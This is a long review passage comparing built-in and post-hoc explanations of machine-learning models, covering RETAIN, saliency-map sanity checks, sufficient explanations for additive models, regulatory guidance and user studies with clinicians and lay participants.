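Both measures improved on all six tasks. The gains in AUC are small, and the stated margins of error overlap on every task except recovery from surgery. Four of the tasks used the same 4,000 stays, so the six results are not independent. Another version, which also modelled noise in the final prediction, had a higher AUC than the version in the table on four tasks. Adding uncertainty did not make RETAIN less accurate on these tasks, and it probably helped a little.

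The improvement in calibration is more convincing, but not all of it comes from letting the spread vary by patient. When Heo and colleagues gave every patient the same σ, the ECE for deaths was 5.03, most of the way from 7.23 to 4.22, and the AUC for sepsis was just as high as when σ varied. For short stays, however, a fixed σ made calibration worse than plain RETAIN's. The comparison also left out temperature scaling and an ensemble of RETAIN models, so it cannot show that uncertain attention is the best way to calibrate RETAIN.

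### Letting the model say "I don't know"

In the next test, the researchers ran each model 30 times per patient and recorded "I don't know" when its predictions varied too much. Plain RETAIN gives only one prediction per patient, so they added Monte Carlo dropout to it. They then adjusted the cut-off for variation until each model was right for about 70 percent of all patients, and counted the wrong predictions among the rest.

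On sepsis, RETAIN with dropout misclassified 2.51 percent of patients, the model with uncertain attention 0.80 percent, and the version with noise in the final prediction 0.17 percent. In a test set of about 2,240 stays, that is 56, 18 and 4 mistakes. The share of correct answers was fixed, so each mistake avoided meant one more patient referred to a doctor, which is a good exchange for sepsis.

The result for pancreatic cancer was much weaker, with an error rate of 14.3 percent instead of 17.5. Sepsis may be an unusually easy case, because the researchers defined it by a rise in a score that depends partly on measurements the model receives, such as the patient's level of consciousness. Sepsis is also uncommon, so a model can classify 70 percent of patients correctly mostly by recognising those who clearly do not have it.

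The researchers also examined which patients were in the "I don't know" group when the models predicted deaths in intensive care. With uncertain attention, the group included 22 patients who died but who the model would otherwise have predicted would survive, compared with 14 for RETAIN with dropout. Those are the mistakes a hospital most wants a doctor to catch, though the numbers are small.

### What the clinicians checked

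Heo and colleagues also asked clinicians to mark the important measurements in the records of a man and a woman from each of ten age groups. Plain RETAIN picked out 75 percent of the measurements the clinicians marked and correctly left out 68 percent of the others. With uncertain attention, the figures were 87 and 82 percent.

One patient had just gone onto a ventilator and had become less conscious. The new model gave weight to both facts with little spread, while plain RETAIN gave weight to blood pressures within the normal range. The new model also gave a large weight with a wide spread to the patient's urine output, which had no earlier reading. A doctor could reasonably take the wide spread as a reason to be careful.

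Agreement with clinicians is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. In another, more objective experiment, the researchers themselves added random noise to some of the inputs. With a cut-off of 0.01 on the attention weight, the new model identified 86 percent of the noisy inputs and plain RETAIN identified 59 percent. But an input with a small weight can still influence the prediction through the recurrent networks.

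The spread does not solve this problem, which was central to the dispute over attention. In the earlier example, valve disease determined the prediction although its contribution was zero. With random attention, that contribution would still be zero in every draw, so its estimated uncertainty would also be zero.

A direct test would be to delete a measurement, rerun the model with the same random draws and check whether the change in the score falls within the spread of the measurement's contribution. In the valve-disease example, the change would fall far outside that spread.

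## Built-in and post-hoc explanations compared

RETAIN's contributions add up exactly to its score, but they can be a poor guide to how deleting a code would change that score. A hospital dissatisfied with this could train whichever black box predicts best and explain it afterwards with LIME, SHAP or a heatmap. Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should trust such explanations when the stakes are high.

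### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong," referring to simpler models that imitate a black box. If the simpler model matched the black box for every possible patient, a hospital could use it instead, so if the hospital still needs the black box, the two must differ for some patients. If they agree for 90 percent of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 percent. A doctor who can't tell which patients those are can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

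A doctor can catch some failed explanations by running both models on the same patient. If the black box predicts a risk of 64 percent and the simpler model meant to explain it predicts 20 percent, the explanation has clearly failed. But two models can give the same prediction for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

Suppose a black box predicts a new arrest for everyone with three or more previous arrests and no one else. In one ethnic group, 90 of 100 people have that many arrests, compared with 10 of 100 in another. A second model that looks only at ethnicity, and predicts a new arrest for everyone in the first group and no one in the second, agrees with the black box on 180 of the 200 people. It imitates the black box with 90 percent accuracy, but it attributes the predictions to ethnicity, which the black box never used.

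Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race except through those two factors. Rudin proposes calling approximations like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

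An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. They show which parts of the image the network used but not why it scored one label higher than the other.

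Rudin's first step is sound for a simple model that stands in for the whole black box, but it does not show that every simple statement about a black box is false. "This model never predicts a risk above 90 percent" could be true without reproducing the model. Exact SHAP values are also correct averages of a model's outputs, though it is a mistake to read them as the steps of its calculation. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that post-hoc explanations leave things out and readers usually can't see what. RETAIN's contributions are incomplete too, because they don't show how the recurrent networks computed the attention weights, but the reader knows exactly what is missing.

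### Heatmaps that survive the loss of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and made a new heatmap at each stage. A heatmap that explains how the network produces its output should change a great deal, because randomizing the weights erases what the network learned.

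Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps throughout, while the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. The maps from integrated gradients looked more stable than they were. A bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original at all.

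In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, even though the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. They compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any trained model. Its output can look like a convincing explanation because people expect a classifier to use the outlines of objects.

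Later work found flaws in the randomisation test, but the warning still holds. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise scores very well on the test, because two unrelated noise maps never resemble each other. They also blurred image regions in order of importance and measured how the prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation did better on this measure than the gradient methods that had beaten it under randomisation.

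They give a good reason for some maps to stay similar. If the early layers ignore a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, so the grass should remain unimportant after the later layers become random. This doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed similar even when every layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that the task may be responsible. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test.

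RETAIN's contribution scores would pass a randomisation test because they are computed from the model's weights, but this is a small advantage, since noise also passes.

A dishonest developer can also fool LIME and SHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built racially biased classifiers for which both methods gave innocent-looking explanations, so an auditor who relied on either method would have missed the bias. Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention weights can be manipulated in a similar way. Hiding the use of race would be harder in a short additive model, where every term is visible.

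### The case for approximate explanations

Because of such failures, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) argue in *Viewpoint* that the future of human-centred explainable AI does not lie with post-hoc explanations. Two papers with nearly the same title defend such explanations.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still give doctors a functional understanding of it, meaning an ability to predict how the output would change if the input changed. The paper cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations improved this ability. It also points out that doctors rely on a specialist colleague's account of a diagnosis even though such accounts often fail to match the mental process behind the diagnosis.

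Their evidence that explanations make doctors more accurate comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All saw an AI system's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Average accuracy on images with and without lesions was 83.8 percent with the heatmap and 79.1 percent without it.

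Both groups found 90.4 percent of the lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The reported rates imply about 10 false alarms per radiologist with the heatmap and 14 without it, among 43 healthy images. Hatherley and colleagues also say that the heatmaps helped clinicians overrule the AI system when it was wrong. Heatmaps did help factory workers inspecting circuit boards in a parallel experiment, who overruled 97 percent of the AI's mistakes with a heatmap and 86 percent without one. But radiologists overruled 51 percent of the mistakes with heatmaps and 58 percent without them. The system was wrong on only about five of the X-rays, so this difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the claim.

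The experiment is good evidence that a heatmap can lead to better decisions than no explanation, but not that the heatmap was faithful. No group used a model with a built-in explanation, so the result can't help a hospital choose between the two approaches.

Hatherley and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that no method has to solve everything. Doctors want to justify a decision, detect discrimination and settle disagreements with the model, and these are separate problems. Records of how a system performed on past patients can help justify a decision even without an explanation. It would be unreasonable to reject a method because it solves only some of these problems, provided that its users know which ones.

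*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes the case for using post-hoc explanations in science. A doctor wants to know how the model works, but a biologist may only want a clue about the disease. Oh proposes "bounded factivity", which means accepting an explanation as true within stated limits and then testing it. The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Their best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the insulin-producing beta cells that most theories emphasise. Heatmaps also suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the distance directly, allowing for age, sex and body mass.

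This is a strong defence for such research. Once the biologists had measured the tissue, the heatmap's faithfulness no longer mattered, and an unfaithful one would only have wasted their time. A doctor who must decide about a patient today usually has no such second test. The example is also not purely post-hoc, since Klein and colleagues used attention among other techniques.

Oh replies to Rudin that a built-in explanation is also a simplification, because an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a black box. That is true, but the black box simplifies the world too. A doctor using a small additive model therefore only has to worry about how well the model matches the disease, while a doctor using a post-hoc explanation also has to worry about how well the explanation matches the model.

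### Explaining a model that someone else trained

The most practical advantage of post-hoc methods is that they work on existing models. A hospital can even apply LIME to a product whose weights the supplier keeps secret. Gradient-based heatmaps need access to the network's internals but no retraining. RETAIN, by contrast, needs thousands of patient records, people who can train it and a new evaluation.

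Rudin concedes that companies have little reason to sell models simple enough for customers to copy, and sees no remedy for this except policy. Where a hospital can choose between equally accurate models, though, Rudin has practical objections to post-hoc explanations as well as doubts about their faithfulness. When something goes wrong, staff have to troubleshoot both the original model and the one that explains it. They may also find it hard to combine the score with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission at once and adjust for it. A list of the factors that influenced a score would reveal it less clearly, because the list covers only the model's inputs.

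### Whether "built-in" is a safe label

The term "built-in" describes where an explanation comes from, but people can apply it to models that nobody understands. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) object in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that the usual test for inherent explainability is "we know it when we see it", which no regulator can audit. They propose a criterion that designers can try to meet.

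The designer first draws the model as a graph in which each node is an input or an operation, then divides the graph into parts. Each part needs a hypothesis about what it does, in words the intended audience understands, and evidence that the hypothesis is true. The evidence can be a mathematical proof or an experiment such as removing the part. The explanation has "structural coverage" when valid hypotheses cover every node. It has "compositional coverage" when further hypotheses explain how the parts combine, all the way up to the full model. For example, if one part calculates a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure, compositional coverage requires explaining whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

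A regression with five variables passes easily. A regression with 10,000 variables has full structural coverage, because each coefficient has a clear meaning, but telling people that "all 10,000 terms add up" would help almost nobody. It passes only if the designer can sort the variables into groups that make sense to the audience. Lipton also argues that a linear model can be too large to follow.

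Merry and colleagues worked through the example of PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. They wrote 12 claims about single predictors, four about groups of predictors such as demographics and treatments, and one about the whole model.

Dense neural networks are hard to divide into meaningful parts because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so nothing in the structure suggests where one part ends and another begins. Merry and colleagues consider a network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output, which has 336 connections and therefore about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to examine. That number doesn't by itself explain the difficulty, since a regression with 336 variables has just as many sets and is trivial to divide.

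Merry and colleagues do not discuss RETAIN, but their criterion is easy to apply to it.

| Part of RETAIN | Claim about what it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | It adds up one list of numbers for each code in the visit | Follows from the formula |
| Weighted sum and output layer | They add up one contribution for each code and a bias | Follows by rearranging the formula |
| Network that computes α | None beyond "it sets the weight of each visit" | – |
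| Network that computes β | None beyond "it sets the weight and direction of each embedding position" | – |

The first two claims are as secure as any in machine learning. The last two parts are dense recurrent networks, and knowing that they set the weights does not explain why a patient's weights have particular values. RETAIN therefore lacks structural coverage of these parts and does not currently meet the criterion. In these terms, the contributions RETAIN calculates are evidence about single predictions, and Merry and colleagues put attention weights and feature attributions in the same category.

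The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so RETAIN may be explainable even though it fails to meet it. Someone might find a simple description of what the recurrent networks do, perhaps that they give heart diagnoses more weight when they are recent, and confirm it by experiment. Choi and colleagues took a small step in that direction when they reversed the order of one patient's visits. Until someone does this for many patients, RETAIN's built-in explanation covers how the terms of each score add up, but not how the recurrent networks set those terms.

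A weakness of the criterion is that the audience decides whether a claim is understandable and whether the evidence is good enough, so two regulators could apply it to the same model and disagree. Meeting the criterion also does not show that the model is right about patients, as Merry and colleagues acknowledge.

### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Some post-hoc explanations avoid Rudin's objection because they are much simpler than the model yet completely true of it. A sufficient explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. As long as those inputs keep their values, changing the others cannot reverse the prediction, at least within a stated range. The difficulty is computing a small set, preferably the smallest, because the full list of inputs is always sufficient but is no use to a doctor.

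An additive model makes this fairly easy. Suppose a patient's score is 2.7 and the model predicts illness for any score of zero or more. The table shows the most that changing each input could lower the score.

| Input | Contribution now | Lowest possible contribution | Possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.3 | −1.2 | 2.5 |
| Heart rate | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If heart rate and temperature both took their worst values, the score would fall by 2.0, to 0.7, so age alone guarantees the prediction. To find the smallest explanation, a program sorts the inputs by how much each could lower the score and frees those with the smallest effect first. A program that followed the table's order would free age first, leaving a score of 0.2, and could then free nothing else. Its explanation, heart rate and temperature, would be correct but twice as long.

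General neural networks have no such ordering, because the effect of changing one input depends on the others. In the worst case, the number of sets to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and each check is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. For neural additive models, Bassan and colleagues calculate bounds in parallel on how far each feature's contribution could fall, then find the smallest explanation by repeatedly halving the sorted list. With 615 features, the second stage would take about ten checks.

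However, additive structure does not make every question easy to answer. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved in *Additive Models Explained* how the difficulty depends on the inputs, the type of curve and the question. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists if standard assumptions in complexity theory hold.

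| Values each input can take | Type of curve | Smallest sufficient explanation | SHAP values for the score | SHAP values for a yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed values | Any | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Many values or a continuous range | Smooth splines | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Many values or a continuous range | Neural networks or boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |

In an additive model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value for the score is its contribution minus its average contribution. SHAP values for a yes-or-no decision are harder to compute, because a program has to work out how often the other terms would push the total over the threshold. With 30 other inputs that are each present or absent, there are about a billion combinations. Rounding the model's weights to low precision makes the problem manageable when inputs have only a few values. A simpler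 solution is to explain the score instead of the decision.

The fast algorithm for neural additive models is consistent with the "hard" entry for neural networks because it still relies on checks that are hard in the worst case. Each check covers only a small network with a single input, which current software can handle. Codes in a medical record are either present or absent, so they belong in the first row. With an additive model of 615 codes, finding the smallest explanation for any patient would take only 1,230 values, two for each code.

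Feature interactions remove most of this advantage. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models whose terms can each depend on several features. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient explanation for these models becomes as hard as for a general neural network, even when the number of features per term stays below some fixed limit. The proof doesn't establish that interactions between pairs of features alone are enough to cause this.

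They also found two ways around the result. One is to keep the interactions sparse, so that few terms share features. A model with only ten pairs, like the one that Bouchiat and colleagues tested, would probably qualify. The other is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. If two terms share a feature, the program lets the feature take a different value in each and requires the prediction to stay the same, even though no real input could combine those values. Suppose that one value of the feature makes the two terms −2 and 3, and another makes them 3 and −2. The real total is 1 either way, but the stricter test also allows −2 with −2, which gives −4, so the feature must stay in the explanation. The resulting explanations can be longer than necessary but are never wrong. Across nine benchmarks, the methods gave much smaller explanations than earlier algorithms did, using models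 that were more accurate than plain additive ones.

RETAIN benefits little from this, because its attention lets every code affect the contributions of codes at other visits. These results concern worst cases and particular questions, so they don't make additive models harder to read term by term. They support Sokol and Vogt's view of timing, because a sufficient explanation of an additive model is produced after the model is trained, yet it is more trustworthy than RETAIN's attention weights on their own.

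### Official guidance

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) found in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that official guidance seldom distinguishes ante-hoc from post-hoc explanations. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but didn't specify how. Witzel and colleagues want post-hoc explanations to be a last resort in law enforcement, finance and health care, if they are allowed at all. They have a commercial interest, because they run a company with its own method for building interpretable models, which the paper presents as an example of innovation.

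Their finding has exceptions. They name one, a report from OSFI, Canada's banking regulator. In OSFI's *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, participants in an industry forum agree that the right level of explanation depends on who needs it and how much is at stake, so a credit decision needs more explanation than a chatbot does. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to consider whether their use calls for an inherently interpretable system or a black box with supplementary tools. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends interpretable models whenever possible.

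A rule that required only "built-in" explanations would treat a five-variable regression and RETAIN alike. Asking what a particular explanation guarantees would be more useful.

| Approach | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP and heatmaps | A trained model; for LIME, only its outputs | Nothing about the steps of the calculation | A convincing explanation that does not match the model |
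| Smallest sufficient explanation | Full access to the model and software that can prove bounds | The listed inputs fix the prediction within a stated range | Impractical for large networks with many interactions |
| Additive model | Training from scratch on meaningful inputs | Each term is that input's whole effect on the score | Missed interactions and misread curves |
| RETAIN | Training from scratch on coded records | The contributions and the bias add up to the score | Effects that pass through the attention weights stay hidden |

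## Studies of people using built-in explanations

Even an exact explanation of a model can confuse the doctor who reads it. *RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that displays RETAIN's contributions and lets medical experts experiment with them. Edward Choi, who also worked on RETAIN, was one of the researchers, and medical experts helped design the program in weekly discussions.

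The data came from a sample of about 1.4 million patients in Korea's national health insurance records. The model used a patient's records from the first half of a year to predict whether heart failure would first appear in the second half. In another task, it predicted cataract.

### What RetainEX changed

RetainEX, the model inside the program, differs from RETAIN in three ways. It receives the gap between visits in three forms: the number of days Δt, 1/Δt and 1/log(e + Δt). A gap of 30 days becomes 30, 0.033 and 0.29, so the networks can use whichever form is most useful. Its recurrent networks process the record in both directions, as PredictPTB does. It also has two embeddings for each code. The recurrent networks use one to compute the attention weights, and the model multiplies the other by those weights to get the contributions.

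| AUC | Heart failure | Cataract |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.906 | 0.953 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.959 |
| RetainEX without time gaps | 0.946 | 0.975 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.975 |

RetainEX still splits its score exactly into contributions, unlike the other models that have outperformed RETAIN on the same patients. Higher accuracy therefore does not always require giving up that split. The plain network read the record in only one direction and without information about time gaps, so the comparison doesn't show that RetainEX would match a black box with the same advantages. Kwon and colleagues credit the second embedding for the rise from 0.905 to 0.946, but reading in both directions could also have caused it.

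Users can add or delete codes and move visits to other dates, and the program then reruns the whole model. The new results show effects that the contributions leave out, such as how attention shifts when a user deletes a code.

Users can also tell the model that a code should count for more or less. The program then adjusts the second set of embeddings to minimise

exp(−s_up + s_down)

where s_up is the sum of the contributions the user wants to raise and s_down the sum of those to lower. The attention weights stay the same because they depend on the first set. The update takes less than a second, but it changes the code's embedding for every patient, not only the one on the screen. Kwon and colleagues corrected one or two patients in this way and found that the average predicted risk in a test set rose from 0.812 to 0.814. They call this better performance, but a higher risk is only better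 for patients who go on to develop the disease. The feature also makes explanations agree with the user's beliefs, which makes them more plausible whether or not the beliefs are right.

### What a few experts can show

In the case study, a fictitious analyst, Jane, looks for patterns among 3,724 patients with heart failure. She notices that one patient, whose predicted risk is only 0.076, had major injuries in May. She deletes the injuries and related drugs, moves the remaining visits closer together and adjusts the model to give more weight to four items, including hypertension and aspirin. The predicted risk rises to 0.600. This is unsurprising, since Jane already knew the diagnosis and set the model to produce higher contributions. With a new patient, an analyst would not know whether to raise or lower the score.

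One expert warned that the contributions give doctors another thing to check and might slow their decisions. Another found some of the charts unintuitive. Both would have preferred a program that picked out a few points worth discussing, as a colleague might. Kwon and colleagues had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses.

A design study with a few experts can reveal problems like these and show which questions users want to ask, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether the program helps doctors make better decisions. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether RetainVis helps users solve problems.

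### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Controlled experiments can test whether built-in explanations help users, but "help" may mean several things. Users may understand the model, meaning they can predict its output. They may trust it, which researchers measure by asking them or by seeing how closely they follow its advice. They may detect its errors, and their own final decisions may become more accurate. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

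*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

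In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the transparent two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistics. Transparency improved understanding, at least for a model this small. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing.

Participants trusted the transparent two-feature model about as much as the eight-feature black box. They said they were slightly more confident in the transparent model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in stated confidence did not reappear in a second experiment with 750 people.

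The researchers tested error detection with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The effect is modest, but it is evidence against one of the main arguments for transparency, that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong.

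Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting errors. In a fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people correct the model less, by about 0.35 standard deviations, when they saw no warning, but there was no significant difference when they did.

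People with any version of the model priced ordinary apartments better than people without one. Showing them the coefficients did not improve their estimates further, and showing all eight made the estimates somewhat worse. On average, participants would have done best by copying the model's prediction.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments. Doctors know what a normal patient looks like, so they might notice an unusual feature in a patient's record at once. But RETAIN can show dozens of contributions for one patient, so it is likely to distract users at least as much as eight coefficients. Transparency did help the researchers, who could design the misleading apartment because they saw from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms. Developers who look for weaknesses before a model goes into use may therefore benefit more than users who see it one case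 at a time.

### Heatmaps and prototypes

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested explanations of a network that identifies birds. They divided 180 people into nine groups. Five groups saw heatmaps from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the network's predictions. The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group that saw only predictions. Groups that saw which concepts mattered, or what change to the picture would have changed the network's prediction, did better than the heatmap groups.

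The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. Akula and Zhu call all five heatmaps "attention", but these are post-hoc explanations, not the attention weights of a model like RETAIN. They measure trust as the share of images for which people correctly expected the network to be right or wrong, which reflects understanding and error detection more than trust. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

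A larger study, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), directly compared built-in and post-hoc explanations of image classifiers. It recruited 950 people for 19 small studies, which covered one post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, and three models built to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with stored patches from training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

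In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to choose the correct answer, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table gives the results for bird pictures, in percent. The last row covers only pictures that the model classified correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
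|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Correct answer chosen from four | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |

The built-in explanations of BagNet and ProtoPNet had no consistent advantage over Grad-CAM. People believed most wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw, though the built-in ones made them somewhat more sceptical than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM was best for choosing between answers, but that advantage disappeared when the model was wrong. People then chose correctly only 26 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 32 percent with BagNet.

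BagNet's explanations are exact, but they did little to help participants identify its predictions. The model predicts the class whose heatmap adds up to the most evidence, so in principle anyone can read the prediction from the four maps. Participants identified the prediction only about half the time when it was correct and 30 percent of the time when it was wrong, because the maps looked too similar.

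Prototype explanations also require a person to see why the model treats two patches as alike, but people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Even if the explanation is faithful to the network's arithmetic, "this looks like that" is misleading when the two patches don't look alike to the reader.

Participants still preferred models that explained their predictions. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones. A doctor who acted on this preference would accept many more mistakes from the model, even though the explanations in these tests did little to help people spot them.

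Kim and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they could not measure whether the explanations helped. They also simplified the displays, so people made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree, which has 511 decision nodes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how such models reach their predictions. This is a fair criticism of the results for ProtoPNet, although the full explanation, with ten prototypes and their scores and weights, might have confused people even more.

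### Prototypes in the clinic

Prototypes look more promising in a study of brain recordings. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that recognises seizures and similar activity by comparing a recording with typical examples. Rudin was one of the two senior researchers. Eight medical professionals who did not specialise in reading such recordings classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart. Half had the network's help only the first time, and the other half only the second.

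Their average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent, and all eight users improved. This large gain doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the screen displayed the network's probabilities for each class next to a matching example. Users could have improved just by choosing the most probable class. To rule this out, Barnett and colleagues would have needed another group that saw the probabilities without the example. They also chose samples on which experts largely agreed, which probably made the network's advice more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

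Other medical studies have the same problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnosis in 23 of 34. In one study it cites, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with AI assistance that included heatmaps, so the AI's prediction may account for much of the gain. In another study, which used examples as explanations, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent.

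### Concepts that people can correct

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 people in total. Some participants got no help, some saw only the model's answer, some saw the answer and the concepts behind it, and some could also change the concepts and see the new answer. Each model used six concepts. Every participant classified ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model classified eight correctly.

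In the first study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request".

| | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts that users could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails classified correctly | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |

The model's answers improved decisions, but the differences between the three groups with AI help were not significant. The concepts did help people detect the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts classified 68 percent of the emails correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. The model got few emails wrong, so this gain barely affected the overall score. The p-value for the gain was 0.047, just below the usual threshold, so the result needs repeating.

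The participants who could change concepts did so mainly where the model had detected them wrongly, as the designers of such models intend. The second study asked 342 people to distinguish two species of sparrow, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to check, such as a striped chest. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks can improve accuracy more than the model's answer alone, but only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. The last condition is the least certain, because people who choose to use the controls may be more careful anyway. Wrongly detected concepts also seem to reduce trust in the model, which is good if users become wary of an unreliable model but bad if they start to ignore correct answers.

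### Convincing explanations of the wrong words

All these studies examine what people do with an explanation. Researchers measure an explanation's plausibility by asking whether people find it sensible. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) shows how much plausibility can differ from faithfulness. The models in the study classified how one person or group in a sentence felt about another. The researchers trained one version in the usual way and another to focus its attention on the words that human annotators had marked as reasons.

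In about 700 ratings, people compared the two models' attention on the same sentence. They found the trained attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time and the ordinary attention sensible 87.9 percent of the time. They judged the trained attention better in 34.7 percent of cases and the ordinary attention better in 18.0 percent, with the rest tied.

Zhong and colleagues then masked one word at a time to find the word that most affected the model's confidence. A reader who checked words in order of trained attention would need to look at 17 on average to reach it. The words ranked above it held 69 percent of the attention, compared with the 50 percent expected from a random ranking. The attention that people approved of was therefore worse than random at finding the most influential word. Deletion tests had already cast doubt on the faithfulness of other attention models, but Zhong and colleagues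 measured both faithfulness and human approval on the same dataset.

On another dataset, where annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average, the same training reduced the search from about eight words to two. Training attention on human reasons can therefore make it more faithful as well as more plausible, but readers could not have told from the raters' approval which of the two datasets the training had worked on.

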